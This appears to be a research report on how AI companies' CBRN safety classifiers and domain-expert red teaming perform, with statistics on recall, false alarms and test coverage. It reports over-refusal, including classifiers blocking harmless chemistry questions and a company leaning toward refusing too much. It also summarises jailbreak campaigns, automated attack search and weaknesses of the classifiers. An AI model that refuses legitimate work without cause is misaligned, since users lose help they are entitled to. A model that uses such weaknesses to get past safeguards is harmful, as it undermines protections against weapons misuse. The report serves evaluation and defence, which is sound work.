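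The list of permitted content mattered as much as the list of forbidden content. Adding synthetic examples of harmless content improved detection of attacks by more than 40% because it let the team lower the classifier's threshold. The team had capped the false positive rate, so a classifier that gave high scores to harmless chemistry needed a high threshold and missed more attacks. Training on the harmless examples taught the classifier to score harmless chemistry lower.

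### Unlearning the general idea of harm

The team trained the chemical weapons classifier to detect only chemical weapons content, so its permitted list includes fraud, hacking and other serious harms unrelated to chemistry. Removing these examples from the training data made the classifier worse. A field-specific classifier of this kind therefore does the opposite of generalizing from common abuse, because its developers train it to let common abuse through.

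Sharma and colleagues also tested whether general training about harm makes a model a better starting point for a classifier. They trained the same classifier from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with only pretraining, one with the usual training to be helpful and harmless, and one with further training to be helpful regardless of harm. The version with only pretraining produced the best classifier. They suggest that safety training gives a model broad ideas of harm, such as that every discussion of explosives is dangerous, which conflict with a precise rule.

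This is weak evidence that training on common harms can make a model worse at recognizing a specialist hazard, because the version trained only for helpfulness also did worse than the pretrained one. Any further training may make a model harder to adapt, whether or not it concerns harm.

### False alarms on harder chemistry

The chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. Neither set contains requests for help with weapons, so the classifiers were flagging questions because they were difficult or used the vocabulary that comes with difficulty.

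Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability rather than to a flaw in the method, because larger classifiers made fewer false alarms at the same detection rate. That is encouraging, but they compared the classifiers at a detection rate of only 20%. A filter in real use has to catch far more, and the advantage of size might be different at higher detection rates.

Ordinary users see fewer errors than people asking about chemistry, a difference that an average over all traffic hides. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 harmless user conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the main model had already refused. The increase for chemistry conversations was about nine times the average, and it is probably larger still for graduate-level chemists.

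### A cheap first stage and a stronger second

The successor to this system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads the request and the answer together, which makes it harder to hide the meaning of one by separating it from the other. Running a capable classifier on every exchange took about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the team added a first stage that uses little compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

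In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second stage is a separate classifier that the team trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, where the final score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Training the probe involves a difficulty with labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat innocent openings as suspicious. The team therefore averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weights each position by

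w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is 1. If there were only two positions, with scores of 3 and −3, the first would get 99.8% of the weight. The probe then learns mainly from the passages that look most harmful. The averaging also stops a single odd word from blocking an answer.

On about 7,000 exchanges where people tried to extract CBRN information, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier. The two also had less overlap in their errors than two separate classifiers did, which is why combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works well. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often. Access to the main model's knowledge evidently wasn't enough for the probe to tell dangerous science from harmless science.

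The table compares four versions of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
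| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Final version, with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% is an increase in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries a year later. When Cunningham's team rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073%, so the fairer estimate is a drop of about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

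The lower cost is certain, but the improvement in robustness is less so. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

A low flag rate also doesn't show that the flags are right. At a rate of 0.05%, a classifier would flag 500 of every million queries. If only ten of those million were dangerous, a classifier that caught all ten would still be wrong in 98% of its flags. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each kind of error, since missing a weapons request could do far more harm than wrongly blocking a homework question.

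### No test on topics left out of training

The natural test of generalization would be to leave one kind of weapon, or one stage of making it, out of a classifier's training data and then test the classifier on it. Neither study of Constitutional Classifiers reports such a test. Nor does *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), an earlier Anthropic study of low-compute ways to monitor requests for help with biological weapons.

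| Study | New in the test | Same as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Styles of attack | Chemical weapons |
| Cheap monitors, Cunningham and colleagues | Styles of attack, and attempts by outside testers | Biological weapons |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues | Attempts by people whose earlier work wasn't used in training | CBRN weapons |

These tests suit the developers' purpose, which was to stop people from disguising requests that the policy already forbids. They are quite good evidence that the classifiers generalize across ways of asking, but they don't show how the classifiers would handle an unfamiliar hazard.

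Reusing a large model might help a classifier generalize. Cunningham and colleagues trained several classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, including one that reused the large main model and retrained only its final layer. On text like the training data, its errors were similar to those of much smaller models, but on the new attacks it slightly outperformed a separate classifier about a quarter of the main model's size. The researchers suggest that the larger model's representations generalize better in ways that aren't apparent from the training data. If so, performance on familiar examples could be a misleading guide when choosing a classifier for rare hazards. But the new attacks still concerned a familiar topic, and nobody in the study had designed attacks against these particular classifiers.

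Coverage may also be uneven within a single field. When outsiders attacked the first Constitutional Classifiers prototype, more than 30 of their reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest of ten CBRN questions, but only four contained one to the hardest. Some questions may have been easier to answer even without a classifier, so this isn't a clean measure of the classifier. But it fits the BioTIER results, where misses also clustered in one topic.

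Anthropic's approach largely avoids the need to generalize to new topics. When a new threat appears, the developers add it to the policy, generate examples and retrain the classifier. This works well for hazards someone has thought of, but the classifier's coverage depends on which hazards the policy's writers anticipate and which ones the model can generate examples of. A model is unlikely to generate examples of an unusual danger that was missing from its own training data.

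### OpenAI's filters for biology

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage in the 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 is a fast classifier that determines only whether content concerns biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then judges the content that does. Anthropic's first stage instead tries to detect harmful exchanges.

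OpenAI's use of separate stages makes sense for rare hazards. The first stage only has to recognize biology, which is a common topic with plenty of training examples and takes no judgment about danger to identify. This stage can rely on vocabulary without doing much harm because it doesn't block anything by itself. A more capable model then makes the difficult judgment about danger.

The drawback is that the two stages' misses add up. If the first stage passes on 99% of dangerous biology and the second catches 90% of that, overall recall is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise recall above 99%. The second stage must also separate dangerous biology from routine biology on its own, which provider-side filters did badly in BioSecBench-Refusal.

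By July 2026, OpenAI had added more safeguards. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for sensitive domains, which monitor the main model's internal state and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI runs them on Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, although it treats all three as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe outputs in real time, or look for patterns across several conversations. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users.

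OpenAI runs the card's benchmarks for disallowed content on the models alone, so the scores don't measure any of these filters. OpenAI does report that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. That figure doesn't show how much harmful activity got through, so it doesn't measure recall. Some of the increase may be false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards can get in the way of harmless users.

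### Three general guard models on chemistry requests

Chemistry allows an unusually direct test of specialist knowledge, because two requests can be identical except for the compound. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three general guard models this way, using 13 compounds from official records of controlled or dangerous substances and 13 matched controls. Each compound appeared in 16 reworded requests, so every percentage below is out of 208 requests.

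| Guard model | Risk-group requests let through | Control requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 74.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 99.0% | 99.0% |

None of the three usefully distinguished the groups. Llama Guard blocked the most requests overall, but it blocked more of the harmless ones. Its 26% recall on the risk group would have looked like a modest success if reported alone.

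All the requests were reworded, and the guard models would probably do better on plain ones. Thirteen compounds per group is also a small sample, since rewording the same request 16 times adds little information about chemistry. Most of the study's wider collection is medicines and psychoactive drugs, so this isn't mainly a test on weapons. Still, a guard model that could tell which compounds were dangerous should have let through clearly fewer of the risk-group requests, and none of the models did.

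Knowing about a compound may not be enough either. The same team asked 22 general language models to identify 100 risk-group compounds and, in separate conversations, to help make or obtain them. When identifying the compounds, the models mentioned regulatory status 65% of the time, compared with 5.5% for harmless reference compounds, so they often had the relevant knowledge. They gave substantial help in 73% of cases where they had mentioned the status and 78% where they hadn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 17 points lower to 8 points higher. These results concern the models' own answers rather than a classifier's labels, but they make it less likely that safety training automatically connects what a model knows about a field to what it treats as harmful.

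### Separating the compound from the request

Shao and colleagues' own system, ChemGuard-MS, uses a molecular screen to estimate whether a compound is dangerous and a separate small language model to classify what the person wants to do. It treats requests for a description or safety advice as acceptable for any compound, but requests to make, alter or obtain a compound as acceptable only if the compound passes the screen.

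This division handles alarming names fairly well. Adding compound names and structures to a request changed 11.4% of the small model's classifications before training and 0.06% (two of 3,328) after. Training can apparently remove most of the reaction to names that LatchBio suspected in general guards, at least when the classifier only has to recognize an action.

Simpler methods did worse on unfamiliar wording. A classifier that compared the general meaning of texts caught 44 of 53 restricted requests in one test, but only 31 of 58 when the phrasing was new. The trained model did much better, agreeing with the correct label on 99% of 31,488 requests. This result is less impressive because the requests were made by combining 492 compounds with 64 templates that the team had examined during development. Almost all the mistakes were on harmless administrative or editing tasks that used the same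 vocabulary as restricted ones.

### How the molecular screen handles new structures

The clearest published test of whether a specialist safeguard detects new hazards was run on the molecular screen. Governments regularly add compounds to their lists of controlled substances. For each addition, Shao and colleagues gave the screen only the records that existed beforehand, then checked whether it would have flagged the new compound.

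The screen represents each molecule as a set of structural features and compares it with every compound already on the list. Similarity is the share of their combined features that two molecules have in common. The screen also compares nine physical and chemical properties. To combine these measures, it ranks the compound against n ordinary compounds and calculates

p = (1 + the number of ordinary compounds that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

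A small p means the compound is unusually close to a known hazard. The screen adds −log p for the two measures and flags the compound if the total passes a threshold. The team set this threshold so that the screen would mistakenly flag about 5% of ordinary compounds.

| Newly controlled compounds | Flagged | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar core structure | 57 | 58 | 98% |
| New core structure | 33 | 49 | 67% |
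| Too few earlier records to score | 0 | 25 | 0% |

The screen missed 17 of the compounds it could score, and 16 of those had new structures. Its overall recall of 84% on scorable compounds doesn't show this difference between new and known structures. A specialist system can therefore also do worse on unfamiliar cases within its own field. The screen still caught two-thirds of the new structures, so it was doing more than looking up known ones.

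The team then added predictions of how each compound acts on the human body. These should be closer to the hazard itself, since molecules with different structures can have similar effects. The expanded screen missed two compounds that the simpler version had caught, and caught only one that the simpler version had missed. The extra predictions also raised the scores of ordinary compounds, so the team had to raise the threshold. More specialist information improves detection only if it separates dangerous compounds from harmless ones better than the existing measures do.

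The complete system looks much safer, but much of its success came from looking up known hazards. In a test with 82 compounds controlled after 2016, it blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain them and held the rest for review, but an official registry contributed to the flags for 59 of those compounds. In the historical test, where it had only earlier records, it blocked 67% of such requests across all the newly controlled compounds and held the other third for review. It let none through because it never automatically approved a request to make or obtain a compound, even a harmless one.

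## What does red teaming by domain experts add?

Domain experts can tell which requests would matter to someone building a weapon and whether an answer would help, something general testers usually can't do. Expert red teaming has uncovered dozens of weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards. But published campaigns mostly test ways of getting known hazards past a safeguard, so they reveal much less about hazards that nobody has listed.

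In domain-expert red teaming, specialists look for harmful requests that a safeguard misses. Most of the public evidence is about biology and comes from the companies that run the safeguards.

### What specialists know

Before anyone tries to break a filter, specialists can help decide what it should stop. For ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI worked with experts in biosecurity, virology and computational biology to map the steps an attacker would have to complete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a safety report from July 2025, calls a step critical if failing at it would seriously slow or deter an attacker, if it recurs across different kinds of attacker, and if AI could do much of the work. Red teamers later used scoring guides based on this map. Without such a map, a tester could spend many hours extracting alarming facts that wouldn't help anyone carry out an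 attack.

Judging an answer also takes knowledge of the field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures how often models comply with harmful requests, but its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts tried a version of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They rated its success at their tasks about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, but they also found errors that could set a partly experienced person back months. A tester with no background in biology would probably have counted those answers as complete successes.

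Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that chemistry testers also couldn't tell from the model's tone whether it had looked up, estimated or invented a quantity, so they had to work it out again themselves.

Biologists also label the examples that companies use to test their filters. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that people with master's degrees and PhDs in biology helped create and validate the company's evaluation data. OpenAI used synthetic labels to test the first stage of ChatGPT agent's filter, which only detects whether content is about biology and had a recall of 96.0%. For the second stage, which judges whether the content is dangerous, biology experts labeled every example by hand and compared their judgments. This stage had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately difficult set that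 included attacks an earlier version had missed. These second-stage figures are only as reliable as the experts' labels, because they measure how well the filter matches the experts' judgments.

Specialists can reduce false alarms too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology requests to a less capable model. It then rewrote the classifier's policy with feedback from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figures from before and after the change to support this.

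### What the campaigns found

Most red teams look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a system to answer many different forbidden requests. Companies focus on these because they expect an attacker to need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months.

OpenAI gives the most detail about its campaign for ChatGPT agent. Sixteen experienced red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety attacked an early version of the whole system, including its filters. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing. The 69 included 25 cases where the system seemed too cautious about harmless biology. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

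When OpenAI tested the model without its filters, the model answered unsafely on 12.1% of the experts' prompts from the campaign, compared with 3.1% of a set of borderline and high-risk prompts that resembled real use. However, the red teamers had experience in attacking models as well as in biology, and OpenAI didn't compare them with equally experienced red teamers from other fields, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from their knowledge of biology.

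AISI's team combined the two kinds of expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, covering ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies and gave some classifiers extra training. Unlike a real attacker, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, and they did not face the system that bans suspicious accounts, which OpenAI had turned off. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

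Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by a test version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none took less than about 33.

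| Campaign | Testers and time | Findings | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology PhDs | 16 people | 16 of 179 submissions above the risk threshold | Patched or judged acceptable |
| ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent, AISI | Four rounds | 7 universal jailbreaks | All patched |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 people past the first question | 4 people answered all eight questions | Test version, not deployed |
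| GPT-5.6, four private firms | More than a month | Number not reported | All mitigated before launch |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Several rounds | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round | Reported ones mitigated |

These counts can't rank the systems, because the testers had different amounts of access and counted different things. AISI's measure of effort is more useful for tracking change over time. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and it reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

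Progress in biology doesn't guarantee progress in other fields. OpenAI reports that AISI often needed only hours to develop its cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and that AISI expects to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say what AISI found in biology.

The number of hours a skilled attacker needs to get past safeguards may also be a poor guide to how hard ordinary users find it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89.6% of novices with access to language models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The researchers inferred this mostly from free-text comments, and people may not mention a refusal if they can simply ask another model. The models dated from 2025, and many tasks were benchmark questions that a company might reasonably allow its model to answer.

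OpenAI's test with novices was more reassuring. People without biology backgrounds took two quizzes on biological threats, and their scores with the safeguarded ChatGPT agent (50.5% and 36.9%) were close to their scores without it (44.7% and 37.8%). But they had only an hour for each quiz, whereas participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

### How often experts disagree

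Public tests rarely report how often experts disagree. According to SecureBio, every prompt in BioTIER needed consensus approval over three rounds. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal and reviewed each other's work. Neither team reports how often its experts agreed before discussion. Requiring consensus probably makes the labels more reliable, but it may also remove or simplify the borderline cases that would be hardest for a filter to classify.

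A raw agreement rate would need careful reading too, because hazards are rare. Suppose two experts each label 10% of a set of prompts dangerous and agree on 90% of all prompts. That sounds high, but each would confirm only half of the prompts the other had flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

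The ChatGPT agent campaign gives a rough idea of how much experts' judgments can differ from a company's. The red teamers considered 110 submissions unsafe, but at most 16 exceeded OpenAI's threshold, so at least 94 (85%) fell below it. Some of this gap comes from different standards, since an answer can be unsafe without being detailed enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that experts don't fully agree about dual-use research and that its policy may conflict with some of their assessments. It says it leans toward refusing too much.

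More discussion might not settle such cases. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a test of biosecurity refusals has no single correct answer, because the right level of caution depends on the law, an institution's values and who has access to the model. Two experts could agree on what a model's answer would enable someone to do and still disagree about whether to block it.

Individual experts also make mistakes on questions that do have correct answers. In one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, the experts' consensus answers scored 80%, while a PhD at the 80th percentile scored 63%. In another, on fixing errors in published protocols, the consensus scored 54% and the median expert 42%. These tests didn't involve labeling hazards, but the results are a good reason not to rely on one specialist's judgment of whether an answer would work.

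### Experts and automated search

Automated red teaming can try far more attacks than people can. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one GPU, to search for universal jailbreaks. A search program can vary an attack, test it and try again without a specialist present for each attempt.

But the program needs a goal and a way to measure success. OpenAI used CyberGym, a benchmark of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. When OpenAI turned off blocking, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the best attack the search had found, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the attack. With the safeguards on, the attack worked on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes.

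Cybersecurity suits automated attack search because a computer can run an exploit and check the result. It is hard to check automatically whether a biology protocol would work, so a search in biology needs an expert, a scoring guide or another model to judge the answers. The GPU hours spent finding attacks that score well on cybersecurity tasks are therefore weak evidence about biology, although the same jailbreak might work in both fields.

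Scoring guides can supply some expert knowledge when no expert is present. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automatic grader used such guides to give participants feedback, and those who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. But the guides listed details that often appeared in answers from a model without safety training, so they measured how closely an answer matched that model's answers, not whether it was correct. If the model repeatedly made the same mistake, the guide could award points for it.

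The answers that got through were usually less detailed than the unrestricted model's. They averaged 4.8 points over the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for the unrestricted model. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, so the gap probably overstates how much the jailbreaks weakened the model.

Automated variation can also make a small set of expert questions look like a large test. Anthropic applied known attack methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 examples, and its system blocked 99.7% of them. This is strong evidence about those attack methods, but 25 questions provide little evidence about how the system handles the rest of biology.

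AI may eventually supply more of the judgment. In one of Anthropic's exercises, six biologists with PhDs each worked with a language-model expert and Claude Mythos 5 on a defensive problem in plant biology. Three of the biologists were specialists in the area and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. A random ranking would put two generalist teams in the top two places 20% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model made up for missing expertise. The exercise also needed independent experts to grade the results.

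For now, people and programs seem to work best together. AISI used both manual and automated testing to find its attacks on OpenAI's monitors, and the private firms that tested GPT-5.6 also combined the two. Specialists can choose the goals and check the answers, while programs search for ways to reach them.

### Too few people

Companies often depend on very small panels for the most specialized judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the human evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. These evaluations tested the model's capabilities rather than its filters, but filter testing draws on the same limited pool of experts.

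If n experts each have an independent probability q of noticing a danger, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − q)^n. With q at 20%, three experts would all miss it 51% of the time, compared with 3% for 16 experts. Experts with the same training aren't independent, so a larger panel from one subfield would help less than this calculation suggests.

Some relevant knowledge is also extremely narrow. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a benchmark of biology questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. SecureBio's staff, who have expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics, also examined the model by hand with its filters off. They found that it still needed human input because of its limited judgment, even though it had outscored every human expert on the knowledge benchmarks. A panel like this can notice problems that benchmark scores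 don't show, but it can't cover every field in which a model might be dangerous.

The same organizations also appear at several stages. SecureBio advised both OpenAI and Anthropic on how an attacker might use AI, tested models for OpenAI and wrote BioTIER, and some of its staff coauthored the novice study. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but if the same people help define the danger and later test for it, a hazard they overlook could be missing from both the policy and the test. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a similar weakness, because the agency that supplied the risk indicators also checked the test results.

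Using the same testers again involves a similar tradeoff. All 16 biology red teamers for ChatGPT agent had taken part in OpenAI's earlier biosafety campaigns. OpenAI values long relationships with testers because those who know its policies and safeguards can work faster. New testers would need more time but might question assumptions that the returning testers share.

### Knowledge that experts can't share

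Specialists sometimes can't tell a company everything they know. The nuclear agency, for example, kept its risk indicators at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic. A classifier can't learn a distinction that its developers aren't allowed to see, unless the distinction follows from the information they do have.

Publishing hazardous test questions would also help attackers, so researchers keep the most useful ones private. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to AI developers and verified researchers, and BioSecBench-Refusal restricts access to its full set of tasks. Anthropic removed the details of its threat models from its public safeguards report. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether the experts chose the right questions or labeled them correctly.

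Secrecy also makes public benchmarks a poor substitute for private ones. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the prompt or the answer for 64.6% of questions in one public hazard benchmark and 72.3% in a virology benchmark with restricted content, compared with 100% in an internal biology trial. Anthropic didn't expect to block every question in the two benchmarks, because the benchmarks' creators had left out the most dangerous ones. The classifiers may have been right to allow the remaining questions because they were harmless, but an outsider can't confirm this without seeing the threat model.

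### Does a patch cover more than the attack that led to it?

Companies usually report that they fixed what the red teams found. A fix stops the reported attack, but a related one might still work. OpenAI reduced the success rate of its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 to zero, but AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had already reported.

Anthropic has some evidence that its fixes generalize. It took about 16,000 prompts from a previous red-teaming campaign and split them by date. It then used a language model to write variations on attacks from the earlier half and trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks more harmless training examples could correct this.

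A 20-fold reduction is impressive, especially since the classifier had not trained on the later attacks. But both halves came from the same campaign, so the attackers were presumably seeking answers to the same questions. Like the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, this test varied how attackers asked but not the hazard, so it doesn't show whether fixing a miss on one hazard improves detection of another.

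OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes tests against jailbreaks from earlier campaigns and new rounds of automated attacks. Repeating old attacks can reveal a weakened safeguard, but a model could pass them all and still miss a hazard that no red team has tested.

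## What can coverage testing show, and what can it not?

Coverage testing can show where a classifier fails and whether an update has made it worse. It can't show how the classifier handles hazards that aren't in the test, and even a perfect score doesn't rule out a surprisingly high error rate. Missed hazards are harder to find after release because companies mostly review what the classifier flags.

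### A grid with too many cells

Coverage testing means checking a classifier against a planned range of harms. The plan is like a grid whose dimensions are hazard, technical field, task, phrasing and language. Each cell is one combination, such as a request in Arabic, using specialist terms, to troubleshoot a procedure in one field.

The cells quickly outnumber any realistic set of prompts. A grid of 12 hazards (as in AILuminate), six fields (as in SoSBench), eight types of task (as in RefusalBench), five phrasings and ten languages has 28,800 cells. Many would make no sense, since most hazards belong to only one or two fields, but even if nine in ten were empty, 2,880 would remain. BioTIER's 15 experts wrote 542 prompts, all in biology. Even if each prompt tested a different cell, a set of that size would leave more than 80% of the smaller grid untested. Thirty prompts per cell would require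 86,400 prompts, or more than two years of work for 15 experts each writing ten a day.

Software testers can avoid testing every combination by making sure that every pair of values appears together at least once, such as each hazard with each language. The two largest dimensions here have 12 and 10 values, so this takes at least 120 prompts and probably not many more. These prompts could reveal that a classifier fails on one hazard in one language. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once. Classifiers may well fail this way on specialist hazards, because these can combine a rare harm, technical vocabulary and a danger that only an expert would infer.

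The way developers build a test can also leave the most important cells with few prompts. SoSBench, for instance, used Llama Guard 3 to choose its prompts, so it probably has fewer prompts about hazards that Llama Guard 3 can't detect.

### Finding gaps and catching regressions

Coverage tests are best at finding failures. If a classifier repeatedly misses a clearly harmful prompt, that shows a gap without any statistics, but a thousand correct answers don't show that the classifier has no gaps.

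Some apparent gaps are due to chance. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts in every one of 1,000 cells, and each cell is tested with ten prompts. About 86 cells would show two or more misses, and about a dozen would show three or more. A tester who reported the worst cells as weak spots would mostly be reporting chance variation. Retesting those cells with new prompts would help separate the real gaps from the chance ones. Chance can also hide a real gap. If the classifier catches only 80% of prompts in a cell, it still has an 11% chance of catching all ten.

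Comparing two versions of a classifier is easier than measuring either one, because both can run on the same prompts. But the overall score can hide most of what changed. If the old version caught 450 of 500 harmful prompts and two possible updates each catch 455, the updates have the same score, even though one of them may miss many more of the prompts that the old version caught.

| | Newly caught | Newly missed | Total caught |
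|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 10 | 5 | 455 |
| Update B | 40 | 35 | 455 |

Update B lets through 35 prompts that the old version blocked. If most of them concern one hazard, an operator should probably reject the update, even though its score went up. Published comparisons rarely include these counts, and Anthropic gave none when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier.

Through repeated tests, researchers also noticed that Llama Guard had become far worse at data protection rules, and that several companies' biology safeguards had changed within three months. The prompts must stay the same for such comparisons, but they don't have to represent real use. Once developers have trained a classifier on the prompts it failed, though, a better score on those prompts is weak evidence about anything else.

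### How much error a perfect score allows

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on n independent test items. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A perfect score on 100 items is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and a perfect score on 3,000 items with a rate of up to about 0.1%.

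This rule can be applied to Anthropic's nuclear classifier, although the results below are calculations from published figures and not numbers that Anthropic reported. Anthropic gave a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If h is the share of test prompts that were harmful, then

0.948h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962, so h = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop reported a total of more than 300, so roughly 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless. Because the published rates are rounded, the number of harmless prompts could be anywhere from about 75 to 86.

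The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 3 / 81, or about 3.7%. The result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research conversations, but doesn't establish it. The detection rate is also uncertain. The classifier missed about 11 of the 219 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%.

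The 3/n rule assumes that the test items are independent. Anthropic generated its prompts from examples supplied by the nuclear agency, and prompts derived from the same example probably succeed or fail together. If each example produces m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. The number of examples isn't public, so take a hypothetical case in which each example produced five prompts and the correlation was 0.5. The 81 harmless prompts would then be worth 27, and the upper bound would rise to 11%. The same problem affects any test that turns a few expert questions into thousands of variations.

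The bound also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Testing ten thousand more such prompts would have lowered the bound without revealing the false alarms that news from the Middle East later triggered.

### One harmful conversation in 100,000

You can't interpret a false positive rate without knowing how rare the harm is. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a company runs the nuclear classifier on ten million conversations. At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The table shows how much the false positive rate then matters. These figures are calculated using Anthropic's detection rate and an assumed base rate.

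| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are harmful | Harmless test items needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 0.03% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 300,000 |

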